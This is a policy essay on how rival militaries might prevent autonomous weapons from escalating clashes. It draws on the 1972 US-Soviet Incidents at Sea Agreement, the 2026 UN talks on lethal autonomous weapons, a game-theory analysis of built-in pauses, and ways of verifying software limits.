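American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other in the 1960s, sometimes to the point of collision. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to stay clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres, and refrain from mock attacks such as aiming guns or torpedo tubes at the other side. Naval officers from both countries also met every year to review incidents.

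The agreement has a good reputation. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations had also improved in the 1970s, which may explain part of the decline, but the officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were bad again. The agreement could not stop a deliberate act. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, where the countries disagreed about the right of passage, but neither side opened fire.

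Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. It would give militaries a forum to share information about how they deploy machine-learning systems, and it could build on existing US-China talks on maritime incidents.

Some rules in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement would suit machines well. Software can apply the ban on mock attacks more consistently than an annoyed captain. But the agreement set no minimum distance and left commanders to judge what was safe, whereas a program would need a number or some other precise rule. The yearly meetings may be harder to reproduce, since officers could question each other about what a captain had been thinking but would need a drone's records to review its actions.

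China's record also gives some reason for caution about rules for military encounters. China and the United States agreed on such rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Such rules reduce accidents when both sides want to avoid accidents, but China may have meant the intercepts to alarm.

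#### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addresses only the last step of an escalation. It would not stop two automated forces from fighting each other with conventional weapons, and it does not cover the software that warns leaders of an attack. Horowitz suggests that the two countries also share an interest in agreements on human involvement in early warning.

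Trump and Xi seemed to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

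The word "major" could exclude the acts that start a flash war. An interceptor shooting down a patrol drone is a minor action, and so is another weapon's return fire. The exchange may become major only after several cycles, when no one has time to intervene.

### In law

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

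On 21 November 2026, a UN review conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not promise that it would be binding (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The conference president said that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). A group of government experts will draft the instrument and may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, therefore argued that a treaty was still possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)).

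#### What the main states wanted

*You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the positions, based on reports by Politico and NPR. Some of the reasons below come from automatic transcripts of the September preparatory talks, one of them published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| State | Position | Reasons it gave |
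|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blocked formal negotiations | Existing law is enough, the weapons could reduce harm in war, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | Proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines | Existing law is enough |
| Turkey | Opposed a binding treaty | New rules should not limit research or go beyond existing obligations |
| United Kingdom | Resisted binding rules | The next step needs broad support and military and technical expertise |
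| China | Open to a new protocol | Rules for new technologies should keep developing, by consensus |
| Austria | Wanted negotiations on a binding protocol | Technology is advancing quickly, and separate national interpretations could undermine the law |

The American reason comes from a Reuters report in Al-Monitor (March 2026). South Korea, Japan and Israel also resisted binding rules. Sources differ on France and Germany. According to Stanciuc, France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises The Guardian, lists both among the opponents of a binding law. A partly binding document could fit either description. The same summary counts China, Iran and Ukraine among the states open to a protocol.

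China risked little by being open while Russia was certain to object, so its openness is weak evidence of what China would sign. Ukraine's openness is more surprising, because Ukraine uses these weapons more than almost anyone and would have to follow the rules in the middle of a war.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did for the ban on cluster munitions in 2008. They have enough support to do so, as 163 states backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. But a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the militaries most likely to meet an automated opponent.

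#### Does the text deal with opposing systems?

Three years of expert talks produced the text that the new process will start from. In its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. It also recommends that people be able to switch the weapon off in time, and that the weapon not change its own mission significantly through learning. These measures are meant to protect civilians, but they are much the same as the caps described above, so they could also slow an exchange.

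The draft does not mention escalation or two opposing systems reacting to each other. However, the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, lists escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns.

Later changes mostly weakened the text. On the last day of revisions in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the text and removed a requirement that people review targets selected by AI before an attack, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. References to predictability and reliability were also removed (Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)). Neither account describes any change that added something about interaction. The final text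 still requires human control and judgement to ensure compliance with the law.

The definition may also exclude some fights between machines. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the final text covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without intervention by their operator. The chair of the talks said that a system's capability matters rather than its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. An interceptor that could bring down a crewed aircraft would therefore probably count even if its owner used it only against drones, but one that could destroy only small uncrewed machines might not.

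Turkey stated for the record that it reads the text as permitting autonomous self-protection within limits a person has approved beforehand. Roff worried about self-protection on the border between India and Pakistan.

A deeper reason for the gap is that the talks concern international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight and whom they may harm. That law has much less to do with whether a clash escalates. An interceptor that destroys only military drones could comply with every rule in the text and still be one side of an exchange that escalates out of control.

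### Why speed is hard to give up

Suppose A and B each decide whether to build an automatic pause into their weapons. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better:

| | B's weapons pause | B's weapons do not pause |
|---|---|---|
| **A's weapons pause** | 3, 3 (the clash stays small) | 1, 4 (B wins the local battle) |
| **A's weapons do not pause** | 4, 1 (A wins the local battle) | 2, 2 (the clash may run out of control) |

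If B pauses, A gets 4 by not pausing and 3 by pausing. If B doesn't pause, A gets 2 by not pausing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by not pausing in either case, and the same is true of B. So neither pauses, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both paused.

American doctrine already contains this reasoning. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, concluding that the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report). A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing the present, so the response is consistent with guidance about the future.

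#### When the dilemma is weaker

The result assumes that losing the local battle is worse than a clash in which neither side pauses. If that clash could lead to nuclear war, the bottom-right cell should perhaps be 0 rather than 2. The game would then be chicken, and A would do better to pause whenever it thought B probably would not, because a local defeat is better than a catastrophe. A government in A's position has a reason to adopt a pause alone, but also a reason to keep quiet about it, because an opponent who knows that A will pause does best by not pausing.

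Repeated encounters help more. Suppose both sides pause until one of them fails to, and neither ever pauses again after that. With the numbers in the table, cheating gains one point immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later encounter (2 instead of 3). If *w* is the chance that there will be another encounter each time, pausing is worthwhile when:

*w* ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 0.5

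Patrols that meet every week in peacetime are far above that line, which may help explain why the 1972 agreement lasted. The opening hour of a major war could be far below it, because a side that wins the first exchange may not have to face a second. Pauses are therefore easiest to agree on for the small peacetime incidents that might start a flash war, and hardest for a planned attack.

Militaries also have their own reasons to avoid the fastest possible weapon. Horowitz argues that they want systems that work, and that leaders dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. A government confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has less reason to automate them. It might also find losing a local battle more tolerable, which would raise the value of 1 in the table.

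Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, wants governments to regulate the response speed of military AI directly. In *The Politics of Speed*, published by the university, he calls for "deliberate friction", including human checks and limits on how quickly models can retrain. He does not say how to get rivals to slow down together, which is the difficult part.

### Can anyone check a software limit?

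An agreement to build a pause into AI weapons would be easier to keep if each side could check that the other had done so. Inspectors can count missile silos and satellites can photograph them, but a drone with a pause or a cap on its response looks exactly like one without. Its owner can also remove either limit with a software update soon after the inspectors leave.

Letting inspectors read the code would expose the weapon to what Scharre calls behavioural hacking, and governments are unlikely to agree to such inspections. Turkey accepted the Geneva text only on the understanding that it would not have to share source code or training data. Even full access might not show whether a pause is reliable. The parts of an autonomous weapon are linked, so an error in one can cause errors in others (Conn, 2025). A pause that works in a test might never trigger in combat because another part has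 failed.

Designers could put a cap on launches in a small separate component that only counts launches and blocks any beyond the limit. Inspectors could check that component thoroughly without learning how the weapon finds its targets, but they would still have to trust that every weapon carried it and that nobody could bypass it.

A government could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its software with a neutral party. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the code. It reveals nothing useful about the code, but changing even one character of the program produces a different string. After an incident, investigators could check whether the program the government showed them matched the fingerprint. This would make it harder to invent a malfunction. It would not prove that the weapon had been running that program, unless tamper-resistant hardware on board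 had recorded which program was running and the record had survived.

Rules about visible behaviour need much less trust. Under the 1972 agreement, neither navy had to inspect the other's orders, because each could see whether the other was aiming guns at its ships. Rivals could similarly agree that their drones will keep a set distance, turn away on a set signal, and not follow an aircraft across a boundary. Hardware can also provide evidence, as the missing modems in later V2Us did.

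Observation works best for checking conduct that happens often. A navy that watches hundreds of encounters can learn whether its rival's drones turn away as promised, but not whether they would pause in the first minute of a war, because the rival can change their settings the night before.
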